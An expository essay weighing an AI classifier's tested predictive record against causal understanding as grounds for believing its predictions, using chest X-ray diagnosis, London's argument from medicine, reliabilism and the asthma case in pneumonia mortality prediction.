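# Causal Understanding and Predictive Record as Grounds for Believing an AI's Prediction

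## Two grounds for believing a prediction

In medicine, weather forecasting and some other fields, some AI systems have predicted outcomes correctly more often than experts. The experts can usually explain what causes the outcome, and a record of successes does not provide that explanation. Sometimes a system's prediction contradicts the experts' explanation, and nobody can say how the system arrived at it. Philosophers, statisticians and doctors disagree about what a person should believe in such cases.

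A radiologist is reading the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough. The hospital's classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, has labelled the image as pneumonia. On past cases the classifier was right more often than the hospital's radiologists. The radiologist reasons that pneumonia fills the air sacs of the lung with fluid, which stops more X-rays than air does, so an infected patch should show up white. The radiologist looks at the image again and sees no such patch.

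The case is invented, but better records of this kind exist. *ReXVQA* (2025), a set of test questions about chest X-rays, compared AI models with three human readers on 200 cases. The AI model MedGemma scored 83.84%, and the best human reader scored 77.27%. Another model, LLaVA, scored 24.75% on the same cases, so a hospital can't use one system's record to judge AI in general.

Disagreements are common too. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared a commercial system with one emergency physician on the X-rays of 920 patients, using a CT scan from within four hours as the reference. For consolidation or infiltration, the clouded lung tissue typical of pneumonia, the system was right in 89.2% of patients and the physician in 83.8%. CT confirmed the finding in 249 patients, of whom the system alone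 caught 60 and the physician alone 42, while both missed 21. The published counts also allow a calculation closer to the radiologist's problem, which is how often the system was right when it flagged a patient the physician had cleared. It was right about 60 of 93 such patients, or 65%, compared with 84% of all 222 patients it flagged. Its alarms were therefore much less reliable when the physician disagreed, but still right more often than not. The physician was a single reader, not a radiologist, and saw only the image, so a better-informed human might have done better.

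The ground for believing the radiologist's prediction is causal understanding, which means knowing what produces an outcome and how, well enough to say what would happen if someone changed something. A person who understands pneumonia can say that the white patch should fade as the infection clears, and that antibiotics will do nothing for a tumour that casts a similar shadow. The ground for believing the classifier's prediction is its predictive record, which means how often its past predictions proved right, on stated cases and by a stated measure. "Right 89% of the time" is incomplete without saying which patients, which finding and what counted as the truth. Damar and Yaman, for example, counted a finding as present even where the CT report called it only "possible". A user needs neither ground where someone can check an answer directly, as a computer checks a formal proof step by step.

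### Understanding the disease and understanding the classifier

The radiologist understands pneumonia but may have no idea how the classifier works. An expert can easily understand a disease without understanding the computation a classifier uses to detect it.

A lack of causal understanding is usually called opacity. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), which calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every one of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes that knowledge impossible, as when a computation is too fast and complex for any human to follow. The definition covers only relevant elements, and people can differ over which those are. One reader of a mathematical proof may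 treat a step as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to count.

A process is opaque in this sense only relative to a particular person or group. The maker of the system that Damar and Yaman tested does not disclose the details of its design or its training data, so the maker knows things about the system that the hospital does not. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, distinguish such restrictions on access from opacity due to the complexity of the computation, which affects all users equally and would remain even if the maker published everything. Humphreys's definition also implies nothing about accuracy, so a process can be opaque and nearly always right, or transparent and useless.

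Much of the dispute about opaque AI confuses explaining a classifier with explaining a disease. A doctor who asks for an explanation of a pneumonia label probably wants to know what is happening in the patient's lungs, but software that explains classifiers generally reports which parts of the input influenced the output. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that these methods describe a model, and through it the data used to build it, without explaining the disease. They extend the point to models simple enough for a person to read in full. A person could follow every branch of a small decision tree and still not know why its questions separate sick patients from healthy ones.

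So learning how the classifier works would not, by itself, give the hospital a better causal understanding of pneumonia, and the classifier's opacity does not take away any understanding the radiologist already has. Whether scientists can learn about a subject from a model they do not understand is a separate, unsettled question. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) discusses Emily Sullivan's proposal that such a model offers only a possible explanation of its subject until researchers reduce their uncertainty about how the model is linked to that subject.

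### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an intervention

An AI's good record of predicting whether patients have kidney disease is no evidence that it can tell whether stopping a drug would protect a patient's kidneys, because the second question is about the effect of an intervention.

Carriero and colleagues demonstrate the gap with simulated patients, for whom they set the causes of disease themselves. In the simulation, diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, but insulin has no effect on kidney disease. They trained a model on 20,000 of these patients, giving it each patient's smoking status, hypertension, age and insulin prescription, but not whether the patient had diabetes. The model predicted well on 100,000 further patients, with an AUC of 0.80 (a measure explained below) and predicted risks that agreed with the observed frequencies.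 Its strongest predictor was insulin, which is sound for prediction because a patient on insulin has diabetes and is therefore more likely to have kidney disease. But it would be dangerous to use the model as a guide to treatment, because taking patients off insulin would not help their kidneys and would probably make them sicker.

A conflict with causal knowledge does not by itself prove a prediction wrong. In the same simulation, Carriero and colleagues made age a cause of kidney disease, yet the model gave older patients a lower risk because its data came from hospital patients. Old age and kidney disease both put people in hospital, so a younger patient there is more likely than an older one to have kidney disease. This pattern holds among hospital patients but not in the general population. A doctor who rejected the model because age is known to raise the risk would have rejected correct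 predictions for that hospital.

The radiologist's question is predictive because it is only about whether the patient has pneumonia now. Even a perfect record at spotting pneumonia would not show that a given antibiotic cures it. Doctors know which antibiotics work from trials in which some patients received the drug and others did not.

### How developers train and test a classifier

Developers begin with a large set of images labelled, for example, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most of these image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of calculation. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* (Zhu, Bak and Gao, 2026) describes early layers that detect edges and textures and deeper layers that detect more complex patterns, such as the shape of an abnormality in the lung. During training, an algorithm compares the network's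 output with the label and adjusts the network's numerical settings to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Developers don't have to specify what causes pneumonia, and the network can come to use anything in the image that helps reduce the error.

The test then uses cases that played no part in training. In an internal test, the new cases come from the same sources as the training data, such as other patients at the same hospital. In an external test, they come from other sources. Zhu and colleagues report that one pneumonia model, built on symptoms, vital signs and blood tests, was 92.0% accurate in the internal test and 88.6% accurate in the external one. They list 18 studies of AI for diagnosing pneumonia and mark nine as having no external test.

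Accuracy depends on where the developer sets the threshold for an alarm, so researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC) instead. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not. Suppose two patients with pneumonia receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it receive 0.6 and 0.1. The patient with pneumonia has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a well-known 2018 comparison that Zhu and colleagues cite, a chest X-ray model had an AUC of 0.851 for pneumonia, and the radiologists had 0.823. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so it is safer to say the model did about as well as the radiologists than to say it did better.

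A doctor cannot tell from an AUC how likely it is that a particular alarm is correct, because that depends on prevalence, the share of cases in a group that have the condition. In Damar and Yaman's study the prevalence of consolidation was 27%, because every patient had been ill enough for someone to order a CT scan. The system flagged 75% of those who had the finding and 5% of those who did not, and 84% of its alarms were correct. Suppose the same system, with the same two rates, reads the X-rays of 1,000 people of whom only 20 have the finding. It flags about 15 of the 20 and about 53 of the other 980, so only 22% of its alarms are correct. Damar and Yaman warn against applying their figures to ordinary emergency patients for this reason.

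### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A classifier can also score well by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the data a model was built on but not under the conditions of intended use. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, repeats the well-known example of a program for telling huskies from wolves that relied on snow in the background and so misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives a medical example, a network that sorts scans into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information in the image. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, point out that marks identifying the hospital can be such a shortcut. An internal test often fails to reveal a shortcut, because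 the new cases come from the same place and the shortcut usually works on them as well.

A shortcut fails when conditions change. Such a change is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to train and test a model and the cases people use it on. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) describes the kinds of distribution shift in terms of probabilities, where x is the image and y is the diagnosis.

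- The inputs change: P(x) differs, but P(y|x), the probability of the diagnosis given the image, stays the same. A hospital buys a scanner from another manufacturer, or starts to treat a younger population, and the classifier meets images unlike those it was trained on.
- The prevalence changes: P(y) differs, but P(x|y), the way the disease looks when it is present, stays the same. A classifier built in an emergency department goes to a screening clinic where hardly anyone has pneumonia. A given faint shadow is now less likely to mean pneumonia, as in the calculation above.
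- The relation between input and outcome changes: P(y|x) differs for some reason other than prevalence. A hospital adopts stricter criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, so that an image which used to count as a case no longer does.

Real changes often combine several kinds, and the boundaries between kinds are less clear than in the formulas. For instance, Abdelsamea and colleagues treat a change in how a disease looks on the image as a separate kind. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses a separate name, "annotation shift", for changes in who labels the images and by what policy.

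The kind of shift matters because the remedies differ, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) stress in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. Suppose a hospital's classifier suddenly produces half as many pneumonia alarms. If pneumonia has become less common, the hospital should lower its estimate of how likely the disease is in any one patient. But if a new scanner is producing images on which the classifier misses cases, the same correction would make things worse.

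### Three positions

Some hold that a tested record is enough to justify believing an AI's prediction about the radiologist's X-ray. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) sums up this view as the assumption that "accuracy trumps explainability". Others hold that a record, however good, does not justify belief without causal understanding of the disease. A third group holds that the radiologist has to weigh both, and that either can outweigh the other depending on the case.

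## The case that a tested record is enough

People who hold that a tested record is enough would tell the radiologist to accept the pneumonia label if the classifier was right more often than the radiologists in tests on similar patients. The radiologist does not need to know how the classifier arrived at the label or understand how the label could be true. People who hold this view can agree that causal understanding is valuable, above all for choosing treatments. But they think a causal argument is a good reason to believe a prediction only to the extent that predictions based on such arguments turn out to be right, and a hospital can measure how often they do.

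### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London gave a much-discussed version of the argument in 2019. Critics of opaque AI had demanded that medical programs justify their advice by citing the causes at work in the patient, as a good human consultant would. London traces this demand to the ancient Greek idea of a *techne*, a productive craft whose practitioners can explain why their methods work. Structural engineers meet that standard because they know enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will stand.

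London's first premise is that doctors often know little about the causes they deal with. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it works. Aristotle noticed that empirics, people with long experience but no theory, often get better results than people who know only the theory. In his example, the empiric knows that eating chicken keeps people healthy. The theorist knows that lean meat is healthy but not that chicken is lean, so has nothing useful to prescribe.

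The next premise is that tested findings in medicine are often better supported than the theories that explain them. A randomised trial can show that a drug helps patients even if the theory that led researchers to it is false, and many treatments backed by a plausible theory have failed in trials.

London adds that clinicians' own judgment is opaque. Patients are often older or sicker than the people in clinical trials, and doctors adjust for the difference as they see fit. It may be unclear what information a doctor used, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have reached the same conclusion. The reasons doctors give afterwards may not be the ones that produced the decision. A classifier has the advantage that a hospital can easily run it on thousands of old cases and count the errors.

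London concludes that the choice between a classifier and its human or computational alternatives should be based on accuracy. Less accurate diagnosis harms patients through missed disease and unnecessary tests. London calls it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models across the board without assurance that some other benefit makes up for this harm.

This argument applies only to the exact task on which a system has been validated. Regulators approve a drug for stated conditions, and London wants similar labels for AI. Developers would have to test a system on data from several settings, look for conditions under which its accuracy drops, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep auditing it in use. London therefore treats a well-known case about asthma patients, described in the next section, as an example of using a system for a purpose for which it had not been validated.

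Other philosophers have developed the comparison with drugs. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski analyse the parallel between machine learning and the process of bringing new treatments into the clinic. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) treats a machine learning system as an ensemble of components, and assesses the reliability of the ensemble separately from the reliability of its use. Under that distinction, a hospital could use a well-made classifier unreliably, for instance on patients its label doesn't cover.

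Aspirin and lithium only partly support London's conclusion. Doctors who prescribed aspirin did not know its mechanism, but they knew what would happen if a patient took it. A record of accurate diagnoses does not provide that knowledge of an intervention's effect. The examples show that doctors can manage without knowing mechanisms, but not that they can manage without any causal knowledge.

The first premise is also truer of some parts of medicine than of others. The physics of why fluid looks white on an X-ray is about as secure as the physics of bridges, and London's recommendation applies only where causal knowledge is lacking. But the radiologist's step from "I see no patch" to "there is no pneumonia" is weaker. In Damar and Yaman's study, the physician missed about a third of the patients in whom a CT scan showed consolidation. A person can have sound causal knowledge and still apply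 it badly, and a test against outcomes would reveal this.

### The track-record argument

If a source is right more often than a person, then a person who mixes in their own weaker judgment will be right less often than one who simply follows the source. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed this argument about political authority, and the epistemologist Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. By this argument, a radiologist should give no weight to their own judgment when an AI is right more often than they are.

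Suppose a source is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Of 1,000 questions, both are right on 720 and both are wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 260, where the source is right 180 times and the person 80 times. Someone who always follows the source gets 900 right. Someone who overrules it in a random half of the disagreements gains 40 correct answers and loses 90, for a total of 850. Giving one's own view some weight changes a yes-or-no answer only if the weight is enough to reverse it, which amounts to overruling the source.

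The argument holds whether or not the errors are related. The source has 100 more correct answers than the person, so when they disagree, it must be right 100 more times than the person is. With these two success rates, the source is right in at least two thirds of their disagreements.

The argument assumes that the person cannot tell which disagreements are the exceptions. Suppose the person can pick out 50 of the 260 disagreements and is right in 40 of those. By overruling the source only in those 50 cases, the person gets 930 right, more than either could alone. Raz and Zagzebski favour preemption, which means letting the authority's verdict replace one's own reasons on the question. Critics of preemption emphasise cases like this one.

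A user also needs to know the success rates of both the AI and the human. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that people already use AI for high-stakes decisions in which it is unclear whether the system or the human is more reliable. London would respond by testing both on the same cases before relying on either. Where nobody has done that, a user can't use the track-record argument to decide which to rely on.

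### Reliabilism

London's argument is about medicine, but reliabilism, a general theory in philosophy, supports the same view. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs. This explains why people can usually trust good eyesight and should not trust wishful thinking. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) contrasts the theory with an older tradition in which justification depends on reasons the believer can call to mind.

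Reliabilism suits classifiers well. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that when a user believes whatever a model outputs, the chance of forming a true belief equals the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* contends that people generally already adopt reliabilism about machine learning implicitly. It adds that some high-stakes uses also need a moral justification, which reliability does not supply.

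In a standard counterexample to simple reliabilism, Norman is clairvoyant but has no evidence of it. He has a hunch that the president is in New York, and such hunches are always right. Simple reliabilism implies that he is justified in believing the hunch, which many philosophers find absurd. The radiologist is in a better position because the hospital has test results for the classifier. If nobody had tested the classifier, the radiologist would be in Norman's position even if it were just as accurate, so the view under discussion requires a tested record and not just a reliable system.

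### Durán's reliability indicators

Juan Durán's computational reliabilism adapts the theory to algorithms. Durán and Nico Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) extends it to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable algorithmic system, one whose outputs are true most of the time.

Durán does not equate reliability with past success. It is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, if and when they occur. A car that started every morning last summer may still be unlikely to start in January. Since nobody can observe a propensity directly, Durán looks for reliability indicators, the methods, practices and knowledge that give people grounds for crediting an algorithm with reliability. There are three types:

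- Technical performance includes accuracy and error rates, but also how well the algorithm tolerates a change of setting and whether similar methods have worked before.
- Scientific practice covers how well the developers built the field's concepts, theories and causal knowledge into the algorithm, and what experts contributed.
- The "social construction of reliability" is Durán's name for the debate, testing and replication through which other people come to accept or reject the algorithm's outputs.

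None of these requires a user to trace the steps from an image to a label, so the system can remain opaque.

Durán argues that a good score is not enough, and gives the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. As a check, they retrained the network with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. In Durán's view, the high score gives no justification for believing that a particular person is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang built no knowledge of these into the network. Developers can also inflate a score by their choice of data and settings. And a model can predict well while being badly wrong about its subject,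 as Ptolemy's astronomy was about the motion of the planets.

A stricter defender of the record could explain the case without any theory of crime. Durán himself doubts that the network would stay as accurate on a larger and more diverse set of photos. If he is right, its record was poor to begin with, and an external test would show this. A face classifier that passed every such test would be a harder case. The strict defender would have to accept its labels, but Durán would still ask how they fit with what is known about crime.

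Causal knowledge of the subject is one of computational reliabilism's indicators of reliability, so the view partly accommodates the demand for causal understanding. But the people who build and examine the system can supply that knowledge, and the user who relies on an output need not have it. The knowledge can also come after the system has produced its output. Durán imagines a version of BenevolentAI, a program that suggested an arthritis drug for COVID-19, with no biology built in. Researchers should not take its suggestion at face value, but they could come to believe it after clinical trials and scientific debate.

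The indicators are hard to apply to a particular system. Durán leaves open how much weight each deserves and what to do when they conflict. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* adds that computational reliabilism explains less about how an indicator makes a system reliable.

### Rare errors and the people who rely on a system

A count of past successes treats all errors alike. Humphreys objects that one error can be serious enough to disqualify a system as a source of knowledge, even if such errors are too rare to affect its success rate. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software reused modules that had worked properly on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the software to store. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. That one failure barely changes the software's success rate, but it would be foolish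 to keep relying on the software unchanged.

Durán answered this objection in 2025 by asking what caused the error. A random fault is bad luck and doesn't make the system less reliable. Users can check whether a fault was random by running the algorithm again under similar conditions, since a random fault is very unlikely to recur. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should stop relying on the system until the old conditions return or developers adapt it. If people judged reliability by the wrong indicator, they must replace it once a better one is available.

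When nobody has thought of the relevant indicator, Durán relies on scrutiny by doctors, scientists and the public. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were under her name. Doctors could have caught the mistake by checking her medical history.

These replies are mainly about what to do once someone has found an error. The radiologist does not yet know whether the label is wrong, and running the classifier again would not help, because a trained network normally gives the same label for the same image, whether or not that label is right.

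In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that proponents of computational reliabilism have paid too little attention to the user, because the process that leads to a belief includes how a person interprets the output. When a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may treat the label as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists should believe the classifier would have to test the radiologists using it, not just the classifier.

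Schmidt and Blatt also hold that the success rate required for a justified belief rises with the moral stakes, so a rate good enough for sorting holiday photos may be too low for a diagnosis. Many philosophers disagree, because they think that high stakes change what a person should do but not what the person is justified in believing.

Most users cannot assess a system's reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would have to tell the certifiers about their main design choices and the problems they foresee. For this requirement, Schmidt and Blatt draw on Alvarado's point in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) that people need some knowledge of a system's inner workings to anticipate its errors. In their view, a good record reduces the need for transparency but does not remove it.

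### Which record counts?

The generality problem, which is older than modern AI, affects every version of the view. A single belief is either true or false, so only a kind of process can have a success rate, and the process behind any belief belongs to many kinds. In an example Beddor adapts from the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of the window one sunny Tuesday afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree outside. The process that produced Smith's belief can be classed as perception, vision, vision in good light or vision on a Tuesday afternoon. These kinds can have different success rates, and Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilists have no satisfactory way to say which one matters.

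The problem is a practical one for the radiologist. Suppose the hospital's classifier performs exactly like the system in Damar and Yaman's study, and it flags a patient whom the radiologist would have cleared. The patient then belongs to all three of these classes:

| Class of patient | Past cases | System was right | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the study | 920 | 89% | 2 points |
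| Patients the system flagged | 222 | 84% | 5 points |
| Patients the system flagged and the physician cleared | about 93 | about 65% | 10 points |

The last class is most like the radiologist's case, but it contains the fewest past cases, so its success rate is the least certain. Dividing those 93 patients into four equal age groups would raise the margin of error for each group's success rate to about 20 points. If the radiologist kept adding details, the class would eventually contain only the present patient, and there would be no record.

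Some reliabilists leave the choice of class to common sense. Beddor describes an experiment in which Jönsson showed people clips from television crime dramas and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 clips, more than half the participants used the same verb. But Buijsman (2023) points out in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that this kind of agreement is little help with AI. People would probably say that a user believes an image's label because the AI says so, and that description applies both to easy images and to images unlike anything in the training data. Classifying beliefs by the evidence behind them has the same drawback, because a user who sees only the output always has the same kind of evidence.

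James Beebe proposed a statistical rule for choosing the class. Dutant and Olsson proved that the rule either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same as truth. In the second case, a radiologist would have to know whether the label was true to know whether it was reliable, so the record would be useless as a guide.

Buijsman's own solution is to measure a system's success only on inputs similar to the actual one, and relative to the content of the belief. Some such restriction seems unavoidable. In one experiment, an image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misidentified them in 97% of possible positions, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Buijsman argues that almost every machine learning system is unreliable when judged over all possible inputs, yet people can clearly get justified beliefs from such systems within a narrower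 range.

It is difficult to say what makes two inputs similar. Buijsman also reports that small changes to a picture of a yellow bus made a network classify it as an ostrich. Two images can look alike to a person and still produce very different outputs, so the radiologist cannot tell by eye whether today's X-ray falls within the range where the classifier is reliable.

London's restriction to validated uses offers a more practical answer. The people who run the test define the class of cases in advance, and the record counts only for cases in that class. Hospitals can apply this rule, and it guards against some mistakes. Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that had been successful in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. The program may still have been right where it disagreed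 with them, but its record in American hospitals could not establish that.

Even a validated use covers a wide range of cases. A label such as "adults with suspected pneumonia in emergency departments" includes some patients on whom a system does well and others on whom it does badly. It also includes both cases where the doctor agrees with the system and cases where the doctor disagrees. The radiologist needs the system's success rate in cases of disagreement, and hospitals could require developers to report it. They could not require a rate for every subgroup, because each would have too few patients. Someone has to decide which differences between patients are worth testing, and doctors often use their causal knowledge to decide.

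Someone who thinks a tested record is enough can reply that radiologists have the same problem. A doctor who is right about 84% of patients may do much worse on faint shadows, and few doctors know their own success rate on them. If the hospital has even a rough figure for the classifier in such cases and none for the doctor, it still has better-tested grounds for believing the classifier.

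## The case that causal understanding is needed

People who think causal understanding is needed would tell the radiologist not to accept the pneumonia label on the classifier's record alone. They can agree that the record is good, but they doubt that a count of past cases, without an explanation of what produced them, is enough reason to believe the next label.

### Knowing where a method will stop working

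A user who applies a record to a new patient has to assume that the patient resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter. The success rate does not show which ways those are, but causal understanding often does. The radiologist knows that pneumonia looks white on an X-ray because fluid has replaced air. From this, the radiologist can infer that the image may look normal early in an infection, before much fluid has gathered, and that white patches are a poorer sign of pneumonia in a heart clinic, because heart failure can also fill the air sacs with fluid. Someone who knew only that white patches had usually occurred with pneumonia could not have predicted either exception.

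A defender of the record would answer that a hospital can test the classifier in a heart clinic, but somebody has to think of doing that first, and patients and places differ in far too many ways to test them all. Researchers have tested whether models built on causes hold up better under new conditions.

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that to establish that one thing causes another, researchers normally need evidence both that the two are correlated and that some mechanism links them. This is called the Russo-Williamson thesis. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Two things can be correlated without either causing the other, as in the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, where insulin was correlated with kidney disease only because diabetes led to both. And a real mechanism may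 have no overall effect, since a drug that lowers blood pressure by one route can raise it by another.

The main objection is that doctors have sometimes been right to accept a causal claim before anyone could explain it. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had the doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Germ theory came later, and many of his colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because it did not fit existing medical theories. If doctors should wait for a mechanism, those colleagues were right to wait, even though women kept dying in the meantime.

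Defenders reply that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of how it works. Semmelweis had some evidence of this kind. A colleague had died of a similar illness after a scalpel cut him during an autopsy, which suggested that doctors were carrying something from corpses to patients. A well-run trial can also provide such evidence, because random assignment rules out most other explanations of a difference between the groups.

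This reply saves the thesis by weakening it. If a trial can show that some mechanism exists, doctors can accept that a treatment works without understanding why, which is what London says they do. The weaker thesis is also little use to the radiologist. Everyone agrees that a mechanism links pneumonia to white patches, but the open question is whether the classifier relies on the patches or on a shortcut. The thesis is also about causal claims, such as the claim that an antibiotic cures pneumonia, while the classifier's label is a diagnosis. A doctor needs to know the mechanism in some detail to work out where a sign or a treatment will fail, but the thesis in its defensible form does not require that.

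### The pneumonia model and patients with asthma

A project from the 1990s shows what can happen when people don't know why a prediction is right. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the data, which cover 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. Clinical experts chose 46 facts about each patient, including age, asthma, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers built eight models using data from 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

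When Cooper and colleagues had each of the eight models pick the roughly 30% of patients most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% of its picks died. The models' error rates were within 1% of each other across the range they examined. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares the project's models by AUC and ranks the neural networks first. On one dataset the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.77. On the data described here, the networks' lead was only about 0.02.

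Another of the project's methods produced rules that a person could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the rule was true of the data. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. None of the 46 facts was about the care a patient received, so asthma appeared to lower the risk of death.

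Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 in 100 patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care and 20 in 100 would die if treated at home. A model trained on the hospitals' records gives these patients a 5% risk of death, well below the average of 11%, so it ranks them among the best candidates for treatment at home. If a hospital sent them home on that basis, 20 in 100 would die instead of 5. No test on past patients would reveal this danger, because the patients in the test set had also gone to intensive care. Testing the model on records from other hospitals would not reveal it either if those hospitals also sent patients with asthma to intensive care.

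Nobody could see what the neural networks had learned, but Caruana and colleagues assume that they had learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because there might be similar patterns that nobody knew about. For instance, if pregnant women also received aggressive care, a network may have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single number that they could change.

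Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the same data with a type of model called a GA2M. It computes a patient's risk as a sum:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the probability of death and g converts it to a risk score. β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the contribution of one fact about the patient, and each fᵢⱼ is the contribution of a pair of facts. A doctor can view every contribution as a graph. The GA2M had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later summary of this work, reports that the GA2M was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. So on these data, at least, using a readable model did not reduce accuracy.

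The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and others that nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, these patients get earlier or more aggressive care. Patients also appeared safer if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. That pattern would disappear if a hospital began to test everyone.

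A doctor can repair the GA2M by setting the contribution of asthma to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Either change would make the model safer for deciding whom to send home, but probably slightly less accurate on the hospitals' records, because the pattern in those records is real. A hospital that chose between the original and repaired models by their scores on past patients would therefore probably choose the original, which is more dangerous. Caruana (2017) later imagined a model built on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, and held that it would still be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

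### London's reply

London answers that the prediction about asthma was correct. Patients with asthma who receive standard care, including intensive care, are less likely to die than some other patients. A hospital could use such a model to find groups who do badly under standard care and might benefit from more care. It would be a mistake to use the model to predict how likely a patient is to die without standard care. London thinks the remedy is to use a system only for the decisions it has been validated for, and that it doesn't matter whether people can read the model.

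As London rightly says, the asthma case does not show that a good record is a bad reason to believe a prediction. The case resembles the simulation of older hospital patients, where rejecting the model on causal grounds would have been a mistake. The danger came from the plan to act on the asthma pattern by sending patients home, which would have removed the care that kept them alive.

London's rule would also have protected the patients. Everyone in the data was an inpatient, so nobody had validated any of the models on people treated at home. Cooper and colleagues wrote that the predictions would need careful validation, preferably in randomised trials, before anyone used them this way.

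But such a trial would have sent some patients with asthma home. Some of them would have died before anyone discovered the problem, unless somebody had foreseen it and kept them out of the trial. Foreseeing it takes some causal knowledge, but it is enough to know that treatment affects survival and that hospitals treat patients with asthma differently, without knowing how asthma inflames the airways.

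London adds that even a simple system would learn the true risk of asthma if it had fuller information about each patient's treatment. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) similarly predicts that a model retrained with the missing information would probably show asthma raising the risk. Both predictions are uncertain, because if nearly all the patients with asthma went to intensive care, there would be few others to learn from. Doctors also send the sickest patients to intensive care, so a plain comparison could make it look as if the care causes deaths. To correct for that, an analyst needs to know why some patients went there and others did not.

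On balance, the case shows that people need some causal understanding to decide what a record is evidence of and to predict what will happen when they act on it. It doesn't show that they need such understanding to believe a prediction about patients who will receive the same care as before. The radiologist's classifier mostly makes predictions of this second kind, since a label cannot change whether the patient has pneumonia now. If the hospital began using the classifier's scores to decide who can safely go home, the radiologist would face the same problem as the 1990s researchers.

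### Is an accurate AI an expert?

People who believe a specialist may be relying on more than the specialist's success rate. A heart specialist who understands the disease can say what would change the diagnosis, consider relevant facts that a standard form leaves out, and recognise a patient to whom the usual rules do not apply. If this understanding is why people should believe experts, accuracy alone does not oblige them to believe an AI.

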